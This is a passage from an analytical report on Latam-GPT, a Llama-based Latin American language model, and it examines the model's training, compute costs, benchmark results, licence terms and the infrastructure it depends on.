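Some evidence suggests that the remedies didn't fully work. vgaraujov found that the released model scored well below Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama on a Spanish test of general knowledge and reasoning. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an earlier draft of that analysis, blamed continued pretraining outright. The later post more cautiously calls forgetting the "prime suspect", because nobody outside the team can test the model as it was before fine-tuning. Florez's slide strengthens the suspicion by showing that the team itself saw forgetting at this stage at least once, though it doesn't show how much of the damage remained in version 1.0.

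The same slides mention an average accuracy figure of "9%-16%" on tests such as MMLU, apparently a gain from continued pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with a ten-point fall, and the figure may describe results that other researchers got with a similar recipe.

Adaptation may also have reduced how much text the model can take in at once. According to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, the base model can handle up to 128,000 tokens. Featherless AI, a hosting company, lists a limit of 32,768 for Latam-GPT in *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026). The lower figure could be the host's own limit, so a developer who wants to use the model for long legal files should test this first.

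### Fine-tuning, and a stage that seems to be missing

The team then used supervised fine-tuning. It says on the model card that the examples covered instructions, conversation and common language tasks, but it doesn't say how many there were, who wrote them, or whether another model generated them.

The team fine-tuned its own continuation of the Llama base model rather than Meta's instruction-tuned version. This gave the team more control over how the model behaves, but meant doing without Meta's work on making its version helpful and safe.

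By late July, someone had reported on LatamGPT's Hugging Face page that the model got stuck repeating the word "assistant" when other software called it through an API. The team warns on the model card that changing the built-in conversation format can make answers end incorrectly, so the bug may come from that format rather than from the model's training.

Florez's slides list a third stage, "Alignment (DPO)". DPO stands for direct preference optimization. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, one that people (or another model) preferred and one that they rejected. For each answer, the software measures how much more likely the model has become to give it, compared with a frozen copy from before this stage. Calling that change Δ, measured in log-probability, the software tries to minimize

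loss = −log σ( β × (Δ preferred − Δ rejected) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. In practice, the model learns to favour the better answer without drifting too far from where it started. Developers often use this to improve tone and to teach a model when to refuse.

The released model almost certainly didn't go through DPO. The model card lists only continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, though it calls them the two "main" stages, which leaves a little room for doubt. vgaraujov describes the same two steps, and the file name ends in "SFT-1.0". The team may plan to use DPO in a later version, or may have tried it and left it out. A developer should assume that the model's only training in good behaviour came from the fine-tuning examples.

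### How much computing it took

Researchers estimate the work in a training run with a simple rule: 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out the adjustments. For Latam-GPT this gives

6 × 70 billion × 300 billion = 1.26 × 10²³ operations

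which matches the "126 million PFLOPs" in Florez's slides, since one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations. Another slide has "126M FLOPs", which is too small by a factor of 10¹⁵ and must be a slip.

Florez then estimates that 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips would need six days. This can't be right for ordinary training, because each chip would have to perform about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the H200's peak for normal 16-bit calculations is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵. Nvidia advertises twice that speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip half the numbers because they are zero, but training a model like this one doesn't normally use them. The estimate probably came from the sparse figure, which gives 5.8 days.

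Real training runs also fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. An efficiency of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. Here are the results on 128 chips, next to Florez's alternative of training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens:

| | Continued pretraining | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 billion | 2 trillion |
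| Operations | 1.26 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Time in Florez's slides | 6 days | 39 days |
| Time at 40% of peak | 29 days | 192 days |
| Chip-hours at 40% of peak | 88,000 | 590,000 |
| Cost at $4 per chip-hour | about $350,000 | about $2.4 million |
| Cost in Florez's slides | $360,000 | $1.2 million |

The $360,000 for continued pretraining therefore looks realistic, but the six days look too short, because 128 chips would provide only 18,400 chip-hours in that time, at nearly $20 each. The estimate depends somewhat on the assumed price and efficiency. At $5 per chip-hour, the money would still be enough if the chips ran at 49% of their peak, which is high but possible.

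The $1.2 million figure for training from scratch is too low. The job involves 6.7 times as much work, so it should cost 6.7 times as much, or $2.4 million. Florez may have multiplied his optimistic 39 days by 256 chips, a number that also appears in the slides, at $5 per chip per hour, which gives almost exactly $1.2 million.

Correcting the figure makes the decision to adapt Llama look better. For $2.4 million, the team would have trained a model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, while Llama was trained on about 15 trillion. By the same formula, Meta's training took about 50 times as many operations as the continued pretraining, so Meta did about 98% of the computation behind Latam-GPT. Repeating Meta's training would have cost the team close to $18 million at the same assumed price.

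The team still had a difficult engineering job. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, but training also needs room for gradients and for the running averages that guide each adjustment, which with common methods brings the total to about 1.1 terabytes. One H200 has 141 gigabytes. (The slides put the memory needed at 140 terabytes, almost certainly another slip, because 128 H200s have only about 18 terabytes between them.)

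The engineers solved this by dividing the model in two ways. Inside each server, eight chips share the calculations of every layer and constantly exchange partial results over links that carry 900 gigabytes per second. Between servers, where the links carry only 50 to 100 gigabytes per second according to Florez, the software splits up the stored parameters, gradients and running averages, and each group of chips works on different text. This keeps the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Dividing a model this way across 16 servers is probably the most transferable skill the engineers gained.

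The cost of one training run leaves out the project's spending on failed runs, learning-rate experiments, synthetic text, fine-tuning and salaries. Rivero reports initial funding of about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF. At market prices, one pass through the corpus would have used about two-thirds of that. Soto and colleagues say the project mobilized close to $3 million in investment, which is a more plausible figure for the whole effort.

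TeleSemana notes that Microsoft's new $250,000 in credits also has to cover the model's running costs. Even if all of it went on training, by the same arithmetic it would pay for only about 70% of another run like this one at $4 per chip-hour. That is enough for useful fine-tuning and small experiments, but not for repeating the run on a newer base model.

### Which languages it serves

The team hasn't published how it divided the 297 billion tokens among the model's three official languages, Spanish, Portuguese and English, so Brazilians, who make up about a third of the region's people, can't tell whether Portuguese got a proportionate share.

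Soto and colleagues describe plans to include text in Indigenous languages and in the programming language Python, because Soto believes that exposure to languages with a strict logical structure helps a model to reason. Díaz considered Indigenous data essential if public services were to use the model. vgaraujov says that the corpus contains Indigenous languages, which may well be true. But the model card lists "Indigenous peoples" and "dialects and languages" only as themes of the data, which could equally mean texts in Quechua or Spanish texts about Quechua speakers.

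Whatever the corpus contains, the team doesn't promise that the model can use Indigenous languages such as Quechua, Guaraní or Mapudungun. It warns on the model card that performance outside the three official languages, Spanish, Portuguese and English, was not a primary objective. The filter, Wayra, works only in those three languages, so its scores for a text in Quechua would mean very little. A ministry that wants to serve speakers of Indigenous languages should treat Latam-GPT as a possible starting point for its own training and testing.

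### What the team has and has not published

In a slide presentation, Florez promises open code, an open training dataset and open benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Of these, only the benchmarks have clearly been released, and only partly.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model | Published; last known update 8 June 2026 |
| Wayra | Published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
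| CHOCLO question set | Published with 104,847 questions; the slides mention 200,000 |
| Trueque question set | Trial version published with 500 questions, of about 2,000 collected |
| Model after continued pretraining only | Not among the project's published models in late July 2026 |
| LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 | Promised "soon" |
| Data catalogue and technical report | Promised "soon" |
| Training code for the main model | Promised in the slides; no public release known |
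| Fine-tuning examples | No release announced |

Some of the delay in releasing the corpus is understandable. A library may have let CENIA train on its archive without agreeing to let anyone download it, and personal details in court records need careful checking before release. Publishing a catalogue of the sources, with the size, country, language and terms of each, would avoid most of these problems and answer most of the open questions about the corpus.

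The intermediate model would be even easier to release, since it needs no permission from the libraries beyond what the finished model already required. Outside researchers could then run the same tests on the Llama base model, the intermediate model and the final one to find out at which stage the general abilities were lost. Anyone planning version 2.0 would also need to know this, because forgetting during continued pretraining calls for a different learning rate or more replay, while damage from fine-tuning can be repaired with better examples at a small fraction of the cost.

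## Does it know Latin America better than other models?

Latam-GPT probably knows slightly more about the region than the Llama model it came from. How it compares with newer foreign models depends on the test, and nobody seems to have published a comparison with the strongest commercial ones. Almost all the evidence about Latam-GPT itself comes from one researcher's blog. There is better evidence on whether foreign models in general know the region badly, as Boric, Valle and Soto assume.

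### How large the gap is in foreign models

The largest test devoted to the region is LatamQA, a set of about 23,000 multiple-choice questions on the culture of 20 countries. Researchers in Chile and France, two of them at CENIA, presented it in March 2026 in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*. They collected articles from Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile" and from subcategories up to five levels below. A sociologist removed irrelevant subcategories, such as lists of a particular school's alumni, which left 154,000 articles. The team then labelled 500 articles by hand for cultural relevance and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

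An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a question and a correct answer from each remaining article, along with three plausible wrong answers. One question asks in which Mexican state the *memela* is a traditional dish (Puebla). Another asks on which day of the month people in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Paraguay eat gnocchi (the 29th). Two experts rejected two questions in a sample of 100, and the team checked 100 answers against the articles and found none that were invented.

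The researchers built a similar set about Spain and gave both to the same models. These are some of the scores, in percent, for questions asked in Spanish:

| Model | Latin America | Spain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-large | 85.4 | 87.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-medium | 83.9 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5 | 88.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 | 76.0 | 6.8 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 71.6 | 81.0 | 9.4 |
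| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 | 79.1 | 10.3 |

Every model did better on Spain than on Latin America. Much of the data about Latin America comes from Spain or from translations of English texts, according to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, and this may explain part of the gap. But the gap is only about two points for the best model from Mistral, a French company. Even the weakest model in the table got more than two-thirds of the Latin American questions right, when guessing would get a quarter, so it would be a stretch to say most of the models did badly on them.

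The true gap may also be smaller than the table shows. Spain's category was so large that the researchers went only three levels down its tree of subcategories instead of five. Articles near the top of the tree are probably about better-known things, so the questions about Spain may be easier.

The averages also hide differences between countries. More than half the questions are about Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, while 180 are about Honduras. With so few questions, a score of 80% for Honduras would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

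The results table in the March paper has a blank row for Latam-GPT, with a note that results from the official release will be added. No completed version seems to have appeared, which is a pity because LatamQA already has scores for many other models.

### Famous facts and local facts

A newer test helps to show which kind of knowledge is missing. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and licensing exams. They separated facts about a place that are easy to find in English reference works, such as major historical events, from facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as the names of folk instruments or of minor local figures. (GPT-5.5 did the sorting, and agreed with human labels about 80% of the time.)

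| Model | Widely documented regional facts | Locally documented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 65.4 | 45.3 |

These percentages are averages over all 91 languages, many of which have far less text online than Spanish or Portuguese, so the scores for Latin America alone are probably higher. But all the models did worse on local facts, including those that did very well on famous ones. Boric's complaint about Calais and Chillán fits this finding better than it fits LatamQA, because LatamQA covers only what is on Wikipedia.

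The same table weakens another premise of the representation argument, that foreign companies won't soon fix the problem themselves. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored ten points higher on local facts than Gemma 3 27B, a slightly smaller model from the previous generation. This gain didn't require door-to-door data collection in Lima. It may owe more to better training in general than to any interest in subjects like folk instruments, but users get more accurate answers about local facts either way.

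Latin America doesn't seem to be the worst-served region, either. Romanou and colleagues found that on about 14% of the regional questions, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either English or the original language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions.

### News sources and stereotypes

A model can do well on a quiz and still serve people in the region poorly. For current events, many assistants search the web, so their answers depend on which sources they find.

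*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested three search engines and four language models with web search on questions about 1,901 news events from nine countries, varying the language of the question and the location of the user. For users searching from their own country in its main language, 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The domestic share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the language models, or roughly 30% to 38%.

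The researchers also measured how often a system kept going back to the same outlets. For two responses that return the sets of outlets A and B, the overlap is

overlap = (number of outlets in both A and B) ÷ (size of A × size of B)

which is the chance that an outlet picked at random from one response matches an outlet picked at random from the other. If each response has five outlets and they share one, the overlap is 1/25. Averaging this over all pairs of responses and taking the inverse gives the "effective number" of outlets, in this case 25. For English questions about events in a single country, all four language models drew on fewer effective outlets than the search engines. For questions in Spanish, Portuguese or French the results were mixed, and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, drew on more.

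The study is limited as evidence about AI in late 2026 because it used events from April and May 2025 and older, mostly small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers counted where the sources came from but didn't check whether the answers were right. The shortage of local news also originates in the search engines, so a developer who added web search to Latam-GPT would probably face it too.

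Stereotypes are a separate problem, and the one that Valle raised at the launch. Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *SESGO*, wrote 4,156 Spanish prompts around Latin American sayings that carry prejudices about gender, race, class or migrants. One prompt describes a black player and a white player and then asks a question that invites the stereotype of laziness. In one version the prompt doesn't contain enough information to decide, so the right answer is "unknown". In another, added facts settle the matter. Their score combines accuracy with the direction of the mistakes:

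bias score = ± √( (1 − accuracy)² + (T − O)² )

where T is the share of answers that are wrong in the way the stereotype predicts, O is the share that are wrong in the opposite way, and the sign shows which group suffers. Suppose a model gets 80% right, with 15% of its answers wrong in the stereotyped direction and 5% in the other. Its score is √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.22. With the mistakes evenly split it would be 0.20, so the score depends much more on accuracy than on direction.

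Robles and colleagues found that methods for reducing bias in English don't carry over well to Spanish, which supports having people in the region work on reducing bias. But training on more regional text may not help. The sayings in SESGO come from the region, and a model trained on more of its newspapers and novels may learn more of its prejudices. No SESGO scores for Latam-GPT seem to be public.

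There is also some weak evidence about tone. In *Advancing Equitable AI*, Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo (2025) put 54 questions about the region, on subjects like corruption and colonization, to six models and 12 Latin Americans. The people's answers were mostly very negative, while ChatGPT's were almost uniformly cheerful. But a dozen people recruited online can't represent the region, and Grok's tone was much closer to theirs, so not all foreign models give such cheerful answers.

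### The independent test of Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT came without test results, so vgaraujov tested it in Spanish against three other models that can follow instructions: Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. The last two are less than half the size of Latam-GPT but roughly two years newer than its base model.

Two of them, both from the Latam-GPT team, cover Latin American culture. According to Florez, the team built CHOCLO by selecting popular people, places and things connected with the region from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of linked facts. For Trueque, it spent six months collecting questions and answers from Latin Americans through a chat site called Copuchat, then cleaned and filtered the data. In vgaraujov's test, the models wrote free-form answers, and another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each one meant the same as the reference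 answer.

The other four tests measure general ability: school and university subjects (MMLU-ProX), grade-school maths (MGSM), understanding of emotions (EQ-Bench) and medical exam questions (HeadQA).

| Test | Questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
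| MMLU-ProX | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | (21.0) | 52.0 |

Gemma's HeadQA score is in brackets because it is lower than guessing would give, so something almost certainly went wrong in the testing.

These figures come from a second, corrected post. In the first, vgaraujov said the Llama model used for comparison was the base model, when it was Meta's instruction-tuned version, and left out Trueque. The omission mattered because Latam-GPT looks like the clear winner on CHOCLO alone.

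vgaraujov argues that Gemma and Qwen trail on CHOCLO because the facts were never in their training data, and that the regional corpus supplied them. That can explain only a small part of the lead. Latam-GPT is 8.2 points ahead of Gemma, but Llama, which never saw the regional corpus, is already 6.3 points ahead. About three-quarters of the advantage over Gemma was therefore there before CENIA did anything. The likeliest reason is size, because a model with 70 billion parameters has more room for obscure facts than one with 31 billion.

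The scores by difficulty are a little surprising too:

| CHOCLO questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 59.8 | 57.1 | 2.7 |
| Intermediate | 33.9 | 32.3 | 1.6 |
| Hard | 24.9 | 23.6 | 1.3 |

Latam-GPT's lead over Llama is smallest on the hard questions, where it should be largest if archives that had never been put online were supplying facts other models lacked. Llama missed 42.9% of the easy questions, and Latam-GPT missed about 6% fewer than Llama did. On the hard questions, it missed less than 2% fewer. Perhaps the corpus mostly reinforced facts that Llama had already partly learned. Or CHOCLO, which was built from popular entries in a public database, may not cover what was in the archives, in which case it would understate what the project achieved.

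### Which differences are larger than chance

Any set of questions is a sample of the questions one could have asked, so a small lead may be luck. For two models with scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the usual 95% margin on the difference between them is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For Latam-GPT and Llama on CHOCLO, this is 1.96 × √(0.239/104,847 + 0.235/104,847), or about 0.4 points. The other comparisons work the same way:

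| Comparison | Latam-GPT's lead | Margin | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, against Llama | +1.9 | ±0.4 | Yes |
| Trueque, against Llama | +2.6 | ±6.2 | No |
| Trueque, against Gemma | −12.8 | ±6.0 | Yes |
| MMLU-ProX, against Llama | −15.7 | ±1.3 | Yes |
| MGSM, against Llama | −10.0 | ±6.4 | Yes |
| HeadQA, against Llama | +0.8 | ±2.6 | No |

Latam-GPT's lead of 1.9 points on CHOCLO is real but small, while its larger lead of 2.6 points on Trueque could easily be noise. Latam-GPT got 271 of the 500 Trueque questions right and Llama got 258.

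Both models answered the same questions, but the formula treats their scores as if they came from separate sets. A more precise calculation counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there are d of these and the models are equally good, the difference in right answers will usually stay within 1.96 × √d. A difference of 13 would exceed that only if d were below 44, meaning the models were both right or both wrong on more than 91% of the questions. That seems unlikely after so much further training. On CHOCLO, the difference is about 2,000 questions. Even if exactly one model had been right on every question, chance would account for only about 635.

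Many CHOCLO questions may concern the same person or place, so the set may be less varied than its size suggests. If only a tenth of the questions counted as independent, the margin of error would grow to about 1.3 points, and Latam-GPT would still be ahead.

Using the full Trueque collection of about 2,000 questions would reduce the margin of error to roughly three points. By the simple formula, the team would need about 2,800 questions to confirm a lead of 2.6 points.

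### Problems that more questions wouldn't solve

The error margins account only for chance in which questions were chosen. The Latam-GPT team wrote CHOCLO and also chose the model's training text, which it hasn't published, so outsiders can't check whether that text included the Wikipedia articles behind the questions or synthetic questions much like them. There is no sign that the team trained on the test itself, but some ordinary overlap between the training text and the questions could produce a lead as small as 1.9 points.

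The AI judge is another weak point. It marked every model in the same way, which makes the comparison reasonably fair, but it may favour a certain style of answer. A model that replies with one short phrase, which is probably the form of the reference answers, could score higher than one that knows the same fact but hedges. Having people from the countries concerned check a sample of the judgments would show how serious this is.

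Latam-GPT and Llama Instruct also differ in both their further training and their fine-tuning, so comparing them doesn't isolate what the corpus contributed. If Meta's fine-tuning is better at drawing out a model's knowledge, the regional text added more than 1.9 points. Separating the two effects would require the version of Latam-GPT from before fine-tuning, which is unreleased.

The losses on general tests look too large to dismiss, and forgetting during training is the obvious explanation. But part of the loss may come from how the tests were scored. MMLU-ProX and MGSM count an answer only if it matches the expected one exactly, so a correct answer with a garbled ending gets no credit. The bug that can make the model repeat the word "assistant" may therefore have lowered its scores. Latam-GPT kept level with Llama on HeadQA, which normally compares the probabilities a model gives to each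 option and doesn't require it to write anything. That fits the scoring explanation, but one test is weak evidence, and vgaraujov ran nearly everything only once. Reading a few hundred of the wrong answers would be an easy way to check whether the bug affected the results.

The CHOCLO results aren't broken down by country, so a Honduran can't tell from them whether the model learned anything about Honduras. There were also no questions in Portuguese, Brazil's main language.

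CENIA has not published a table of scores that would fill these gaps. The technical report promised on Hugging Face is supposed to explain the evaluation method. Florez's slides include a chart comparing models of 20 billion to a trillion parameters on the team's own benchmark, but no description of how the team ran the test.

### Frontier models and looking things up

vgaraujov left out the strongest commercial models on purpose, because it is fairer to compare a model with others of similar or smaller size. That makes sense for judging the team's work. A teacher choosing a tool doesn't care about size, though, and no frontier model seems to have public scores on CHOCLO or Trueque.

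The closest available comparison is *INCLUDE-2.0*, where GPT-5.5 scored 27 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on locally documented facts. Latam-GPT beat the same Llama model by 1.9 points on CHOCLO. The tests differ, and GPT-5.5's lead over Llama is probably smaller in Spanish than across 91 languages. But it would have to be far smaller for Latam-GPT to come out ahead, so the frontier models probably know more about the region, even though they aren't the newest ones.

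Someone could test directly whether Latam-GPT knows Latin America better than other models, using a public set of questions from Romanou and colleagues. The set includes more than 10,000 Spanish-language questions from outside Spain, 425 questions from Brazil and 2,897 in Guaraní from Paraguay. Native speakers checked them, and about 78% of the whole set had never appeared in an earlier benchmark. Exam boards wrote most of the material, and none of it comes from CENIA. Coverage of Central America is poor, with 20 questions from Nicaragua and none from Honduras or Guatemala.

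A model also doesn't need to have memorized a fact if software can find it and include it with the question. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, tested this on 5,848 LatamQA questions with a model of only 3 billion parameters. The model alone got 60.2% right. When software searched the Wikipedia articles the questions were based on and supplied the five most relevant passages, the score rose to 93.4%. In a smaller Portuguese test on literature, it rose from 53.4% to 93.2%.

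That setup favors retrieval, because every question came from one of the articles being searched. Real users will ask about things that nobody has written up. Poulenard and colleagues point out that Wikipedia under-represents traditions passed on by word of mouth or through craft work, and their collection has 1,306 articles on music but 140 on crafts. Still, a model less than a twentieth the size of Latam-GPT gained 33 points when it could look things up, far more than any gain on CHOCLO from further training.

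### What is left of the representation argument

For the argument to hold, Latam-GPT had to beat both Llama and the newest foreign models. It did slightly better than Llama, missing 60.5% of the CHOCLO questions after about 300 billion more tokens of training, compared with Llama's 62.4%. This is consistent with a team being able to add regional knowledge to a model, but the method closed only 3% of the shortfall and needs a lot of improvement.

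Latam-GPT has done worse against newer models so far. Gemma 4 31B, which runs on much cheaper hardware, did far better on the questions from Latin American users. For most purposes, those questions deserve more weight than CHOCLO because they are closer to what people in the region ask. CHOCLO is the better guide for someone who needs obscure facts about plants or minor public figures and can't connect the model to a search tool. Latam-GPT may well be the best of the four models for that person.

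A school that chose Latam-GPT would also have to accept weaker maths and general knowledge in exchange for the regional facts. Soto worried that pupils would get George Washington as their example, but a local hero isn't much of an improvement if the model gets the arithmetic wrong. By these scores, the newer foreign models are the safer choice for a classroom today.

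## Which parts of Latam-GPT does Latin America control?

Latin Americans hold the regional training text, copies of Latam-GPT's finished weights and the experience of making them, all of which would be hard for anyone abroad to take away. They rent or borrow most of the other things the model depends on. Meta did most of the training for version 1.0, and CENIA's team did the rest on Amazon's servers, so the claim on LatamGPT's Hugging Face profile that the model was "built entirely in the region" is wrong for that version.

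Suppliers could withdraw some layers much faster than others. A cloud company can close an account within days, but Meta cannot delete a model file from a computer in Lima.

### What the Llama licence requires

Everyone who uses Latam-GPT has to accept the Llama 3.1 Community License. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the download page for a smaller model in the same family, reproduces it in full. The licence costs nothing, applies worldwide, and lets people change the model, pass it on and sell services based on it. It also sets these conditions:

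- **Name.** Anyone who distributes a model made from Llama must put "Llama" at the start of its name. That explains the clumsy official name, Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0, which no politician used at the launch.
- **Attribution.** The distributor must include the licence and a copyright notice, and must prominently display "Built with Llama" on a website, interface or document.
- **Very large companies.** A company needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. Latin America and the Caribbean has about 660 million people, so the rule affects only foreign giants.
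- **Acceptable use.** Meta forbids crime, fraud and harassment, as one would expect, but also military uses, espionage, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery.
- **Termination.** Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks a term. That person must then delete Llama and stop using it.
- **Disputes.** Californian law governs the licence, and only Californian courts can hear disputes about it.

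Under these rules, Chile's navy can't use Latam-GPT for military planning, and a Brazilian utility can't let it operate the grid, whatever Chilean or Brazilian law allows. A state with full control of its AI would make such decisions itself, even if few people would want version 1.0 running a power grid. The rules might also change, because the licence incorporates the acceptable-use policy through a web address, where the policy tells readers to find the latest copy. It is debatable whether a stricter policy would bind someone who had accepted the old one.

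Another clause in Llama's licence could affect the libraries and universities in the project. Users lose their licence on the day they sue Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property. A publisher that found its books in Llama's original training data would have to choose between suing Meta and using Latam-GPT. Users must also indemnify Meta against other people's claims over how they use or distribute Llama, which is an open-ended commitment for a small non-profit like CENIA.

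CENIA owns the changes it made, and Meta still owns Llama. The two are hard to separate in practice because CENIA's further training adjusted Llama's existing parameters. CENIA could publish a file containing only the differences between its parameters and Llama's, but nobody could run that file without a copy of Llama.

The Llama 3 licence prohibited using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (kemitchell, 2024) shows that Meta dropped this ban in version 3.1, so a Latin American university can use Latam-GPT to write training examples for a model with a different base. However, the naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. Even a model that Latin Americans trained from scratch would probably need a name starting with "Llama" if its training text included answers from Latam-GPT.

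### Why this is not open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, has disputed Meta's use of the term for years. *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* gives three reasons why the Llama 3 licences are not open source: they restrict the purposes people can use the model for, discriminate between users, and rule out some fields of activity. In an earlier statement on Llama 2, the Initiative described Meta's offer as "resources available to some users under some conditions".

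Latam-GPT has the same three problems, because CENIA can't give users rights over Llama that Meta never gave CENIA. Publishing the corpus and the training code would make the project much more transparent, but the model still wouldn't be open source as long as it contains Llama.

Meta can also set new terms for each new model. The Llama 4 licence excludes people in the European Union from the models that handle both images and text, as noted in a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum. This doesn't affect existing users of Llama 3.1. But if CENIA wanted to build version 2.0 on a newer Llama, it would have to accept Meta's terms for that model, which could exclude Latin America.

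### Why nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy

The weights are files that take up about 140 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. To answer a request, software reads the numbers in these files and does the calculations on the same machine, without contacting Meta. A ministry could run the model on a computer with no internet connection.

Meta could therefore enforce termination only by legal means. It would have to find out about a breach, win a case in California, and then persuade a court in the user's own country to enforce the result. This would be slow and might well fail against a government that runs the model in its own building. A company with customers or bank accounts in the United States would have more reason to worry.

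Hugging Face, also a US company, could take down the download page. That would stop new downloads from the official source but wouldn't delete existing copies. Hugging Face showed 891 downloads in late July, and although some were probably repeats or automated tests, plenty of copies must exist. A user called StudioRose95 has also posted what appears to be a copy under the name "aaaaaaaaaaaaa". A few national libraries could make the region's position safer by each keeping a copy, at almost no cost.

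Nobody can switch off the team's copy of Llama, but its knowledge still becomes outdated. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, so any later information must come from the regional text the team added. Replacing Llama with a base model trained in the region would take far more computing. Meta reports using 7 million chip-hours to train the 70-billion-parameter version, about 80 times the estimate for Latam-GPT's continued pretraining.

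### The rented computers

The team trained version 1.0 on Amazon Web Services. Marca Chile wrote in June 2025 that the model was training at centres such as the University of Tarapacá, but the launch reports from AFP, Euronews and IntelliNews all name Amazon's cloud. Amazon could have stopped the project by withdrawing its servers during training, but it could no longer control the model once the team had downloaded it.

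The service that answers requests now runs on Microsoft's Azure. The $250,000 that Microsoft promised in October 2026 is in cloud credits, not cash, according to TeleSemana, so CENIA can spend it only on Microsoft's services and only until February 2027. The agreement also gives Microsoft some influence over future development. Its AI for Good Lab will advise CENIA directly on its technical plan, according to TEKIOS's *LatamGPT suma el respaldo de Microsoft* (2026). CENIA is presumably free to ignore the advice, though that may be harder if it hopes for more credits. The memorandum doesn't specify the terms on which others may use or change the model, and nothing suggests that Microsoft has gained rights over it.

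How much would it hurt if Microsoft left? The 140 gigabytes cover only the weights. Each conversation needs more memory, about a third of a megabyte per token in a model with Llama's design, so one that fills 32,768 tokens takes up another 11 gigabytes. One Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, which is too tight, but two are comfortable. At $4 per chip-hour, the cost is

2 chips × $4 × 8,760 hours = about $70,000 a year

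or some $23,000 for the four months from the announcement to the end of February. That is less than a tenth of the credits, and CENIA could probably find $70,000 elsewhere. A service with thousands of people using it at once would need many more chips and would be much harder to move.

Compression lowers the cost of running the model. Featherless AI offers a version that stores each parameter in one byte instead of two, so the weights need only about 70 gigabytes and fit on a single H200, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy. Featherless set up its own service using the public weights, which shows that hosting doesn't depend on CENIA or Microsoft.

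But whoever runs the servers may be able to see what people ask. US authorities can legally demand data that US cloud companies hold, even on servers in other countries. A health ministry that put patients' questions through Latam-GPT on Microsoft's Azure would therefore place that data partly under US jurisdiction. It could avoid this by running the model itself, if it had the hardware.

### The supercomputer in Arica

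The University of Tarapacá's supercomputer in Arica was meant to reduce this dependence. Valverde reported in February 2025 that the university had contributed $5 million to install it. A year later, IntelliNews put the cost at $4.5 million. Other reports give figures as high as $10 million, which may include buildings, power supply and later expansion. Some may also have confused the machine with a separate AI computing centre planned by two universities in Valparaíso, which TVR reports will cost roughly $10 million. The best estimate for the Tarapacá machine seems to be $4.5 million to $5 million.

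The machine was almost certainly not used to train any published version of Latam-GPT. At the launch in February 2026, the press described it as still being installed or yet to be installed. In early December, a researcher from the university spoke on the radio about "the project to install" a high-performance computing centre in Arica, according to Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026). Nearly two years after the university put up the money, there is no sign that the machine is running.

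It could still be useful when it arrives. If a server with eight H200s costs around $350,000, which is a rough assumption, $4.5 million buys 12 or 13 servers, or about 100 chips. Continued pretraining on the scale of version 1.0 would take such a machine

88,000 chip-hours ÷ 100 chips = 880 hours, or about 37 days

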